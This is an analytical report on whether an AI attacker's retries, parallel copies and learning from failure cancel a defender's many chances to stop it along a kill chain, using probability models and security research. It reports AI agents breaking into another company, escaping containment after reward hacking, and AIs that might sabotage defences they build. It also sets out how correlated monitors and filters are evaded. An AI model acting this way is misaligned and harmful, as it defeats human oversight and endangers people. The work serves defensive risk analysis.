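# Do retries, parallel copies and learning from failure cancel a defender's many chances to stop an AI attacker?

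## Why a chain of stages is said to favour the defender

A kill chain describes an attack as an ordered series of stages, all of which must succeed for the attacker to reach its goal. The term comes from military targeting, and computer-security teams have used it since about 2011 to describe how intruders break into networks. People also often use the idea to answer warnings that an advanced AI system could sabotage its developers, seize power or kill people on a huge scale. They argue that an attack of that size would need many stages, each of which gives someone a chance to stop it.

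In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 by releasing a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) names defences against each of the AI's tools (disease, hacking and persuasion). Against airborne disease, Buterin supposed that cleaner air, early warning with quarantine, and a mild boost to immunity would cut transmission by factors of roughly 4, 3 and 1.5 respectively, or ten to twenty in all. Buterin does not expect humans to come out of such a war unharmed, but argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

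Other sceptics question different stages. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that takeover stories assume a synchronized worldwide attack that nobody detects while it is being prepared. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that he has never seen anyone carefully work out how superintelligence leads to everyone's death. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says of building a pathogen that if one piece is out of place "the whole thing collapses". The obstacle Xing describes is the difficulty of the work itself, so it needs no defender. An attacker can sometimes practise difficult work out of sight, but it is much harder to practise getting past a guard who is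 watching.

Some replies rest on the AI being far more capable than its opponents. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the same reporters that the particular route does not matter. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, but feared that a stronger AI would think of one the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures.

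A more modest reply is that the attacker may get many tries at the same stages. Software can run in many copies, retry easily and pass on what it learns. A reader commenting under *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* points out that people must talk and read to share knowledge, whereas AI systems could share their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a related worry in September 2026 after a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. In passages quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he describes agents "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group" and fears that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. The takeover is a forecast, but a count of stages might mislead when the attacker's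 members do not mind failing.

This report uses five terms in fixed senses. An *attempt* is one try at either a single stage or the whole chain, and ten attempts at one stage are very different from ten attempts at the whole chain. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, and many can run at once from the same weights. A *campaign* is all the attempts that one attacker makes towards one goal, however many instances make them. An *adaptive attacker* changes its next attempt based on how earlier ones failed. The *response window* is the time between the first action that a defender could detect and the defensive action that ends the campaign.

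### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

The standard version for computer networks dates from 2011, when Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted a targeting sequence from US military doctrine. All three worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and their concern was espionage by patient, well-funded groups that come back for years. They divided an intrusion into seven stages:

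1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses targets and researches them.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious software into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, most often by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the malicious code runs, through a software flaw or because a user has been fooled.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, so that access lasts.
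6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the intruder's server, and the intruder can now steer it.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what it came for, usually copying data out.

People mostly cite the paper for its claim that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain". Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that such intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to what they saw as the conventional wisdom.

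The second half of their argument, which gets less attention, is that repeated attempts could work in the defender's favour. They assumed that these groups make intrusion after intrusion and adjust each time. But intruders reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down, so each blocked attempt at the whole chain leaves the defender with a set of traces. The defender can also take a blocked package apart to learn what the later stages would have looked like. If the next attempt shares even one of those traces, the defender can block it, however new the rest is. Their conclusion is that defenders keep the advantage if they update faster than the intruders change.

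The supporting case is a campaign against Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March the company's response team detected an email to five people that was disguised as a notice from an aerospace institute. Its attachment exploited a flaw that the software's maker had announced but not yet fixed. A second email came the next day with a new subject, new recipients and a new attachment, but the team blocked it because the sender's address, exploit and installer were the same. The third email, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and a zero-day exploit, which used a flaw unknown to both the vendor and the defenders. But it carried the same installer and backdoor, and was sent through the same internet address as the second email. The team stopped it too, ten days before Microsoft acknowledged the flaw.

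This is thin evidence. Three attempts in one campaign, reported by the team that stopped them, cannot show how often the method works, and the paper could not have included a campaign that the team missed. An illustrative example elsewhere in the same paper is less favourable to the defender. In it, the intruder returns after three months with new packaging and new delivery infrastructure. The detections that had worked at those stages now fail, and only protection at another stage stops the intrusion.

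The reasoning also assumes that cost constrains attackers. Hutchins and colleagues say that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical. Guido (2014), in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, disputes the attacker's supposed advantage because attackers have limited resources and cannot invest equally in every opportunity. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* calls it unrealistic to expect an attacker to use a zero-day at every step, and notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, used only four. These assumptions were reasonable for human teams. If AI makes new tools and infrastructure cheap, attackers have less reason to reuse old ones, and defenders lose some of their best source of advance warning. How far this has happened is an empirical question.

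### Two slogans that are both true

A much older saying in security, known as the *defender's dilemma*, suggests instead that the attacker has the advantage. Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, which rejects the saying, words it as defenders having to be right all the time while the attacker needs to be right just once. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* makes a similar point about AI, observing that a defender may have to guard against a wide range of attacks while an attacker needs only one method that works.

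The best-known reversal is by Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intrusions. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) first states the familiar problem that an intruder needs to exploit only one of the victims to compromise the enterprise. He then adds an *intruder's dilemma*, which is that the defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start responding. Later writers made the stronger claim that an intruder must avoid detection at every step. Zeltser quotes another practitioner, David Bianco, as saying in 2023 that attackers "have to get everything right throughout the entire attack lifecycle". In Bejtlich's more careful version, detection only starts a response, and whether it happens at all depends on how much of the network the defenders can see, which they often can't control.

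The two slogans describe different parts of an intrusion. The defender's dilemma applies to getting in. If an intruder emails a thousand employees and one opens the attachment, the intruder is in, even if the other 999 delete the message. But it then controls only one machine, probably not the one it wanted. The intruder's dilemma applies to the steps that follow. The intruder still has to keep its access, find its way to something valuable and get that out, and each of these steps leaves traces that somebody might notice. Having many possible victims makes the early stages easier to pass, but not the later ones.

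*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on measuring AI risk, expresses the same structure in probabilities. It treats the chance that an attack succeeds as a product over stages. In two of these stages, acquisition and delivery, an attacker can substitute one route for another, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one route works. Counting only one route makes the total too low. Substitutes can exist after entry too, so the split between getting in and what follows is only approximate. Similarly, a low probability for one chain of stages does not make the outcome unlikely, because other chains may also lead to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes its routes to catastrophe as illustrative rather than "a necessary sequence of stages", and separately counts outcomes that involve no single catastrophe, such as gradual and permanent loss of human control.

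Bejtlich also remarked that the more systems an intrusion touches, the more likely someone is to notice it, so an attacker running many copies also leaves more traces. A month later, however, Bejtlich (2009) made a point in *The Problem with Automated Defenses* that favours such an attacker, warning that automated defences are the easiest kind to penetrate because an intruder can try them repeatedly.

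### The one-shot baseline

The intuition behind the staged argument is easy to put into numbers. Give each of the seven stages a 50% chance of success, let the stages be independent, and let the attacker run the chain once:

(1/2)⁷ = 1/128 ≈ 0.8%

The 50% is illustrative, not measured, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the attacker passes each stage 80% of the time, it gets through the whole chain 21% of the time. At about 91% per stage, it gets through half the time.

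*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) uses a model of this kind to simulate the Hugging Face incident as five events: the model games its task, escapes containment, gains usable access, persists, and goes undetected. A simulated run counts as an incident only if all five occur. The paper describes its model as simplified, with fixed probabilities, and the same is true of the baseline. Both leave out most of what is in dispute, because multiplying the probabilities relies on four assumptions.

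**The attacker makes one attempt.** A defence that stops most attempts is strong if a failure finishes the attacker, but weak if the attacker loses nothing by failing and can try again. Probability models can show how quickly repeated attempts, at one stage or at the whole chain, raise the attacker's chance of success above 0.8%. Finding out how many attempts an AI attacker really gets takes controlled tests and records of intrusions, while attacks outside computing show what happens when a failure uses up people, materials or secrecy. More tries may not help at every stage. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* reasons that AI will greatly increase the number of attacks only if it helps with *every* step that currently limits the rate, and only if defenders do not gain as much or hit back harder as attacks increase. At some stages, more tries may barely help at all. RAND researchers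 cited in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards, though they thought this could change if AI became part of the decision chain.

**The stages are independent.** Multiplying does not require independence. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, the product is exact if each number is the chance of passing a stage *given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones*. It can be wrong if each number is estimated for its stage alone. Suppose a defender faces either a skilled intruder who passes any stage nine times in ten or a clumsy one who passes one time in ten, and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of passing any single stage is 50%, and multiplying seven of these gives the baseline of 0.8%. The actual chance of passing all seven is about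 24%, thirty times higher, because an intruder who has passed the first five stages is almost certainly the skilled one.

Defences can fail together for a similar reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an optimistic calculation in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and, if their failures are independent, all fail together once in ten billion cases. A flaw shared by all ten would make joint failure far more likely. In the thread under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Abram Demski suggested that the shared flaw in *AI 2027* could be that the AIs that want to take over are also building the defensive technology, and could build it badly. Tom Davidson answered that this would be risky for the AIs, since human experts might spot the ideas they had held back. Evidence on whether failures are independent comes from probability models with linked stages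 and from incidents in which one weakness compromised several defences.

**The attacker does not learn.** In the baseline, a second attempt at the whole chain has the same 0.8% chance of success as the first. That chance should rise if the attacker learns and fall if the defender learns, as Lockheed Martin's team did. The net effect depends on who learns faster. Mathematical models can set out the conditions under which each side gains, and tests that compare an AI's early attempts with its later ones can measure how much the attacker improves.

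**Someone acts on the alarm.** The baseline counts every failed stage as the end of the attack, but a defender can notice an intruder without stopping it. Hutchins and colleagues separate the two in a grid that lists six kinds of defensive action for each stage: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Detection alone only produces an alert, and a person or program must then judge whether it is real. If most alerts are false, the real one may wait a long time while the attacker keeps moving. Studies of false alarms bear on how many alerts a defender can check, and the timings of real intrusions bear on how long the response window stays open.

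## The arithmetic of retries and parallel copies

The 0.8% baseline allows one run through seven stages at 50% each. Suppose instead that the attacker can start again after every failure, at no cost and with the same odds. Its chance of getting through at least once in N attempts at the whole chain is one minus the chance that all N fail:

1 − (127/128)ᴺ

The chance of at least one success rises slowly with repeated attempts at the whole chain. It is about 7.5% after ten attempts, and it takes 89 attempts to reach 50% and 294 to reach 90%. These numbers would be reassuring against a human conspiracy, because few groups could fail 88 times and still be free to try again. But 89 attempts may not be many for software that costs little to run.

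The formula also assumes that every failure sends the attacker back to the first stage, and often it doesn't. An intruder with a stolen password who fails to open a database still has the password, and can have another go at the database alone. This is *kept progress*: a passed stage stays passed, so a later failure does not send the attacker back to the start. Suppose the attacker may try each stage up to four times. It gets stuck at a stage only if all four tries fail, which happens one time in sixteen, so its chance of passing all seven is

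(1 − 0.5⁴)⁷ = (15/16)⁷ ≈ 64%

Four attempts at the whole chain, starting over each time, give only 3%. The gap is just as wide when measured in single-stage tries, with the stages equally hard in both cases. An attacker that keeps its progress needs 14 tries on average, two for each stage. If it has to start over after each failure, it needs seven successes in a row, which takes 254 tries on average.

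Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks*, proved a general version of this result. Their attacker needs k steps forward, and their defender blocks some of its moves, but a blocked move costs the attacker nothing except that move. If at least a fraction τ of moves always gets past the defender, and a move that gets past succeeds with chance p, then an attacker with T moves reaches its goal with probability of at least

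1 − k(1 − τp)^(T/k)

If the attacker divides its T moves equally among the k steps, it fails any one step with probability (1 − τp)^(T/k), and the probability that it fails at least one is at most k times that. With seven steps, p = 50%, and a defender that blocks nine moves in ten, an attacker with 700 moves still wins more than 95% of the time. If the defence has stopped improving and the attacker has enough time, blocking at this rate slows the attack without making it much less likely to succeed.

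Defenders can sometimes undo an attacker's progress. Valizadeh and van Dijk mention that renewing cryptographic keys at intervals can push an attacker back to its initial state. Rebuilding machines from clean copies has a similar effect. In the example, a defender who could send the attacker back to the start after every failure would raise the average number of tries from 14 to 254 without making any stage harder.

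### When detection ends the campaign

So far the defender has only blocked. Now let it end the whole campaign whenever it catches a try. Each try at a stage has one of three results: the attacker succeeds, with chance s; the defender catches it, with chance d; or neither happens and the attacker tries again. Call P the chance that the attacker eventually passes the stage. After an uneventful try it is exactly where it was before, so its chance from there is again P:

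P = s + (1 − s − d)P

Moving the last term to the left gives (s + d)P = s, and therefore

P = s / (s + d)

The number of tries doesn't affect the odds, because uneventful tries only delay the result. Sooner or later one try is decisive, and the result depends only on which kind of decisive try comes first. Someone who rolls a die until it shows a one or a six has an even chance of seeing the six first, however many rolls it takes.

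With s = 50%, d = 10% and unlimited tries at each stage, the attacker passes each stage with chance 5/6, and all seven with chance (5/6)⁷, or about 28%. That is far above the one-shot figure of 0.8%, but without detection, success would be certain. Most of the gain from retries comes from the first few. Four tries per stage already give 23%, which is nearly two thirds lower than the earlier figure of 64% for four tries without detection.

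The attacker's chance of winning depends on the ratio of d to s. Suppose the defender makes every stage ten times harder, so that s falls to 5%, but the attacker also becomes ten times harder to notice on each try. Its chance of winning is still 28%, though winning takes longer. If success and detection are equally likely, even unlimited retries leave the attacker with a 1/2 chance per stage, which gives the 0.8% baseline again. A defender can therefore miss most tries, as long as it catches them about as often as they succeed and acts when it does.

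The last condition is easy to overlook. In the formula, d is the chance of a detection that *ends the campaign*. Suppose the defender still notices one try in ten but follows up on only a tenth of those detections, and the others don't affect the attacker. The effective d is then 1%, and the attacker's chance of passing all seven stages rises from 28% to 87%, even though the sensors are the same.

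Stopping an intrusion doesn't always end the campaign behind it. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models an attack that starts with a deceptive email and ends with control of the devices that operate a power grid. (MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of intruders' techniques.) For each step, the paper estimates the hourly chance that the attacker advances, stays put, or goes back to the start because the defender has detected it. At the hardest step, getting malicious code to run after a user has followed the link, the attacker has a 22% chance of advancing in a given hour and a 65% chance of going back to the start.

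Applying s/(s + d) to each step in Outkin and colleagues' model and multiplying the results gives 3.9%, close to their own rough figure of 4% for an attack that succeeds undetected. But detection in the model ends only one run of the attack, and the attacker then sends another email. At 3.9% per run, 18 runs give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. Outkin and colleagues observe that the attacker succeeds with high probability if it has enough time. In one simulated campaign, it was detected repeatedly in the early steps, finally got through, and then held its position for at least 200 of the model's time steps. The hourly chances come from published research and expert opinion, and Outkin and colleagues call them rough approximations, so the model's structure deserves more weight than the 4% figure.

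### Many tries inside one response window

The formula s/(s + d) also assumes that tries come one at a time and that the defender can act between them. Parallel copies can violate that assumption. Take a harder stage, where each try has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection. Trying one at a time, the attacker wins 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. Now let it launch 100 tries at once, before anyone can respond:

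1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The defender will almost certainly notice, since the chance that none of the hundred tries sets off an alarm is about one in 38,000, but the tries will be over before anyone acts on the alarm. Shortening the response window would help the defender because fewer tries would fit into it, while doubling d from 10% to 20% would make no difference to tries inside the window. If only ten tries fit, the attacker's chance of success is 9.6%. That is hardly more than the chance with unlimited tries made one at a time, because a defender who catches one try in ten would allow roughly ten tries before stopping the attacker. With fifty tries the chance is 39%, and with 300 it is 95%.

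All this depends on the tries being *independent*, meaning that each has a 1% chance whatever happens to the others. A hundred lottery tickets give you a hundred times the chance of winning the jackpot if their numbers are all different, but no better chance than one ticket if their numbers are all the same.

A burst also gets the attacker through only one stage, and it reveals the attack. The attacker has to complete any remaining stages within the same response window. Suppose all seven stages are this hard and the attacker can run 100 copies against each one before the defender reacts. It passes all seven about 4% of the time. With 500 copies per stage, it passes them 95% of the time. If it made its attempts one at a time, its chance would be about one in 19 million. Valizadeh and van Dijk point out that captured machines can make their own moves in parallel, so the number of copies may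 also grow during the attack.

Whether seven stages fit into one window depends on how long each takes, and more copies do not speed up every stage. In the power-grid model, the malicious code has to wait until the user of the infected computer connects to an engineering workstation. A hundred copies on that computer cannot make the user connect sooner. A burst can work on stages that run at computer speed, but not on stages that wait for people, deliveries or office hours. An attacker could pass the slow stages quietly and save the burst for a fast stage near the end, when the alarm it raises matters least.

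### One particular target, or any of many

The calculations so far treat the chance of success as if it belonged to the try. Often it belongs to the target. Suppose that one target in ten has a certain flaw, and that the attack works half the time where the flaw exists. A single try at a randomly chosen target then works 5% of the time, and putting that number into the retry formula for fifty tries gives

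1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If all fifty tries are at the same target, this is badly wrong. Nine times in ten the target has no flaw to exploit, so the attacker's chance of success can never exceed 10%. It reaches 9.4% after four tries, and the other 46 add almost nothing. The formula goes wrong because each failure is evidence that the target is sound. After four failures, the chance that this target has the flaw has fallen from 10% to 0.7%, and the chance that the fifth try works has fallen from 5% to about 0.3%.

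If the attacker spreads its fifty tries over fifty different targets, the 92% is correct again. So retries help an attacker a great deal when any one of many targets will do, but little when it needs a particular one. For example, an AI that wants computers to run on can take any poorly guarded ones it finds, while an AI that wants to alter its own developer's training records has to get into that developer's systems.

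Some older work on internet crime makes a similar distinction based on cost. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so it needs victims worth much more than average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the cost of mass attacks to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year. For example, knowing a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

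That protection comes from the attacker's expenses, and AI may reduce them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry association, argues that AI lets attackers approach the quality of a tailored attack at the scale of a mass one, though still at some expense. An attacker that can study each target at little expense can try many targets and still choose its attempts well. That would help it most where any target will do, but it would not create a flaw in a target that has none.

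However, "any of many" also applies within a single target when it offers many routes. *Core Collapse* describes a route as a series of defensive layers that the attacker must pass, and a breach as success on at least one route. If each layer lets the attacker through 10% of the time, a three-layer route works 0.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 such routes works is 9.5%. The 10% ceiling above was for one kind of flaw, and an attacker that gives up on that flaw can look for another.

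But routes overlap. One stolen credential may open several routes, and one defensive measure may close several, as the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges. Targets overlap too. If "one in ten" describes software products, and all fifty organisations use the same product, then either all fifty have the flaw or none does. Trying all fifty is then no better than trying one fifty times, and the attacker's chance of success falls back to 10%.

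### Failures with a common cause

A *common-cause failure* is a single flaw that defeats several defences or several attempts at once, so it hurts whichever side was relying on having many.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, set out the arithmetic for a defender who runs two intrusion detectors, A and B. If A misses a fraction Q_A of attacks and B misses Q_B, it is tempting to multiply them. The correct expression has a further term:

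chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is large when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 90% of attacks are of a familiar kind, which each detector misses 2% of the time, and 10% are of a new kind, which each misses 82% of the time. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks overall, and both miss 6.8%, rather than the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. This is because most attacks that get past one detector are of the new kind, which usually gets past the other as well.

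Even the 6.8% figure holds only for a fixed mixture of attacks, and Littlewood and Strigini remark that attackers control the mixture. An attacker that sends only the new kind gets past both detectors 67% of the time, even though the detectors haven't changed. Test results averaged over past attacks can therefore be a poor guide to how detectors will perform against an adaptive attacker.

The covariance can also be negative, which is better for the defender than independence. This happens when each layer is strong against the attacks that tend to get through the others. Two average detectors with different weaknesses may work better together than the two best detectors, if the best two miss the same attacks.

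Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's thirteen root name servers, which help computers find one another by name, to show that the value of extra servers depends on the threat. A fire is very unlikely to hit all thirteen. Having to guess a separate password for each multiplies an intruder's work by thirteen. A defect that opens a back door in every server makes the extra servers nearly worthless. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, having thirteen gives the attacker twelve more chances.

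The best-known experiment on independence tested ordinary software. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the study. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same geometry mistake, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

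Knight and Leveson cautioned that this was one application, and that redundancy could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. Some advocates of the method attacked the study anyway. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different companies' agents, in different programming languages,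 often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in threes. This cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they take as strong evidence that redundancy is useful in practice. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst trios still failed on 419 tests, about as many as a typical faulty program did alone.

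Copies of one model share more failures than different models do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small or a few generations old, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution barely changed the overlap in failures, which was greatest on difficult boundary cases.

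Even models from different companies may share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures probably overstate how much the models' blind spots overlap, because an event nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

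None of these studies involved break-ins, so they apply to attacks only by analogy. They do suggest that a hundred copies of one model are worth far fewer than a hundred independent tries. In the earlier example, each try at a stage had a 1% chance of success. If that is because the model can solve only 2% of such stages, and solves those half the time, then 100 copies working on one stage will succeed 2% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 independent tries. Similarly, if a defender builds seven monitors on one model, one for each stage, their combined protection may be closer to that of one monitor than to that of seven independent ones.

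Shared failures hurt an attacker less than they hurt a vote in one respect. A vote needs a majority, whereas an attacker needs only one try to work and can often tell which one did. Six of the students' programs and 27 of the AI agents' programs never failed, so at least one program was right on every test. Most of the programs could do these tasks, however, and the result might not carry over to stages at the edge of a model's ability. A second model with different weaknesses would still probably add more to an attack than the hundredth copy of the first.

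Identical copies also put the attacker at a disadvantage because a defender who catches one may be able to stop them all. If the copies run on a developer's servers, the developer can switch off the model or the account behind them. A trace that identifies one copy may also identify the rest, as the reused installer did in the Lockheed Martin case. When one catch ends the campaign, s/(s + d) applies to all the copies together. With d = 10%, the chance that fifty tries in a row all go unnoticed is about 0.5%.

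If the copies run on hardware that the attacker controls, or the defender removes only the copy it has caught, the attacker loses one copy per catch. For an attacker that has plenty of copies and doesn't mind losing any of them, this is nearly the same as retrying without penalty and keeping its progress. So the same hundred copies could seriously hurt or help the attacker, depending on who can turn them off and how quickly.

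### Which assumption favours whom

In the table of results, "the chain" means seven stages at 50% each. Rows that do not mention the chain cover a single stage, target or pair of detectors, so their percentages are not comparable with those for the chain.

| Assumption | Result in the example | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The first failure ends the campaign | 0.8% for the chain | Defender |
| The attacker can restart the whole chain freely | Even chance after 89 attempts at the chain | Attacker |
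| Progress is kept, with four tries per stage | 64% for the chain | Attacker |
| Each try also carries a 10% risk of a detection that ends the campaign | 23% with four tries per stage, 28% with unlimited tries | Defender |
| The defender acts on only a tenth of its detections | 87% for the chain, with unlimited tries | Attacker |
| A hundred independent tries fit into the response window | 63% for a stage, up from 9% | Attacker |
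| The attacker needs one particular target, which may lack the flaw | 10% after fifty tries, where the simple formula gives 92% | Defender |
| Any of fifty independent targets will do | 92% | Attacker |
| Copies share blind spots | 2% for a stage, down from 63% | Defender |
| Detectors share blind spots | Both miss 6.8% of attacks, up from 1% | Attacker |
| Catching one copy stops them all | 0.5% chance that fifty tries all go unnoticed | Defender |

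The percentages in the table follow from numbers chosen for illustration, and modest changes to those numbers can reverse the conclusion. With s at 50%, the attacker's chance of passing all seven stages is 28% if d is 10%, 51% if d is 5%, and 6% if d is 25%. Nobody knows d to within a factor of five for an attack that has never happened, by an AI system that may not exist yet. The Cloud Security Alliance doubts that anyone could cleanly measure the variables in its own formula, even in principle. It compares the formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy from mostly unknown quantities.

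Correlation is harder to estimate than the individual chances, and risk models often leave it out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, for example, omits correlation between stages. Testing may not be able to supply the missing estimate. Butler and Finelli argue from work at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. The same objection applies to the optimistic calculation about ten AI safety techniques.

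Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities because a model can show that one design beats another over a wide range of inputs, or that the answer depends mainly on one quantity, even though they do not expect it to predict precisely how many attacks will get through. Here, several quantities matter more than the number of stages: whether a failure loses the attacker its progress, how many tries fit into the response window, what share of detections leads to action that ends the campaign, and how much the tries tend to fail together. Tests and incident records can provide some evidence about each. The formulas hold s and d constant, so they leave out learning by the attacker or the defender.

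## When attacker and defender both learn from failed attempts

Suppose a thief faces a lock with four dials, each running from 0 to 9. If the lock gives no clues before it opens, the thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. A single guess is equally likely to open the lock in both cases.

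Computer defences can give similar clues. An intruder can often see whether something blocked an attempt, how far the attempt got, and how long the block took. An error that reads "wrong password" instead of "unknown user" confirms that the username exists. An instant refusal suggests an automatic rule, while a block that comes an hour later suggests that a person investigated.

Even a yes-or-no result helps an attacker if it rules out many possibilities at once. A wrong password rules out only that password, but if a network blocks uploads above a secret size between one and a million bytes, an intruder who always tries the middle of the remaining range will find the limit in about 20 tries.

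### How many tries it takes to get past a filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many yes-or-no answers an attacker needs to find something that a filter misses. Their main example is a spam filter that treats a message as a list of features, such as which words it contains. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send others to see whether they are blocked. The spammer wants a message that gets through with as few changes as possible from the ideal sales pitch.

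Their main theorems concern linear filters, which give each feature a weight, add up the weights, and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer turns the blocked message into the accepted one, a feature at a time. At some point the filter must stop blocking the message, and the feature just changed must affect the filter's decision. Finding that feature takes at most one try per feature. If the features are quantities, such as a message's length, the spammer can then measure how much each one counts by repeatedly halving a range, as with the upload limit.

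Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets spammers as close as they like to the passing message that needs the least change. For features that are either present or absent, such as words, they gave another method that makes at most twice the minimum number of changes. Both methods take a *polynomial* number of tries, meaning the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If it grew exponentially, each extra feature could double the number of tries.

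The spammer can do this without understanding the whole filter. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word matters to the filter can be NP-complete, meaning no fast general method is known. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends their evasion result to a broader class of filters, where the attacker again doesn't need to map the line between what passes and what doesn't.

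A polynomial number of tries can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each one 1,000 times with each of three word lists. The median attack took between about 9,000 and 261,000 tries, depending on the filter and the list. More than half the attacks ended within 17% of the minimum number of changes, but 16% of attacks on one filter and 28% on the other could not start, because no change to the body of the message changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer tries.

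Attackers learn almost nothing from failed attempts against some defences. One of Lowd and Meek's examples is a filter that blocks everything except two messages. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by searching a set of possible messages that grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion possibilities. A good password works the same way. So learning from failure helps an attacker most against defences that have to let through a wide variety of harmless things, because the attacker can then use near misses to work out what to change.

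### When the defence resets

The spam theorems assume that the filter stays the same throughout. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether the knowledge needed to beat a filter today would still be useful tomorrow if its owner retrains it often. In a *moving-target defence*, the defender keeps changing the system, for example by moving machines to new addresses or rebuilding them from clean copies, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date.

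A simple model of this goes back to Wellman and Prakash, in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Adaptive Cyber-Defense Scenario*. An attacker probes a server, and each probe either takes control of it or makes the next probe more likely to work. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, give the chance that a probe succeeds as

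1 − exp(−a(n + 1))

Here n is the number of earlier probes since the last reset, and a is how much the attacker learns from each one. The paper's simulations use a = 0.05, a value that was chosen, not measured. The first probe then works 4.9% of the time and the tenth 39% of the time. This attacker has a better than even chance of getting in within five probes. It would need fourteen if every probe had the same 4.9% chance as the first.

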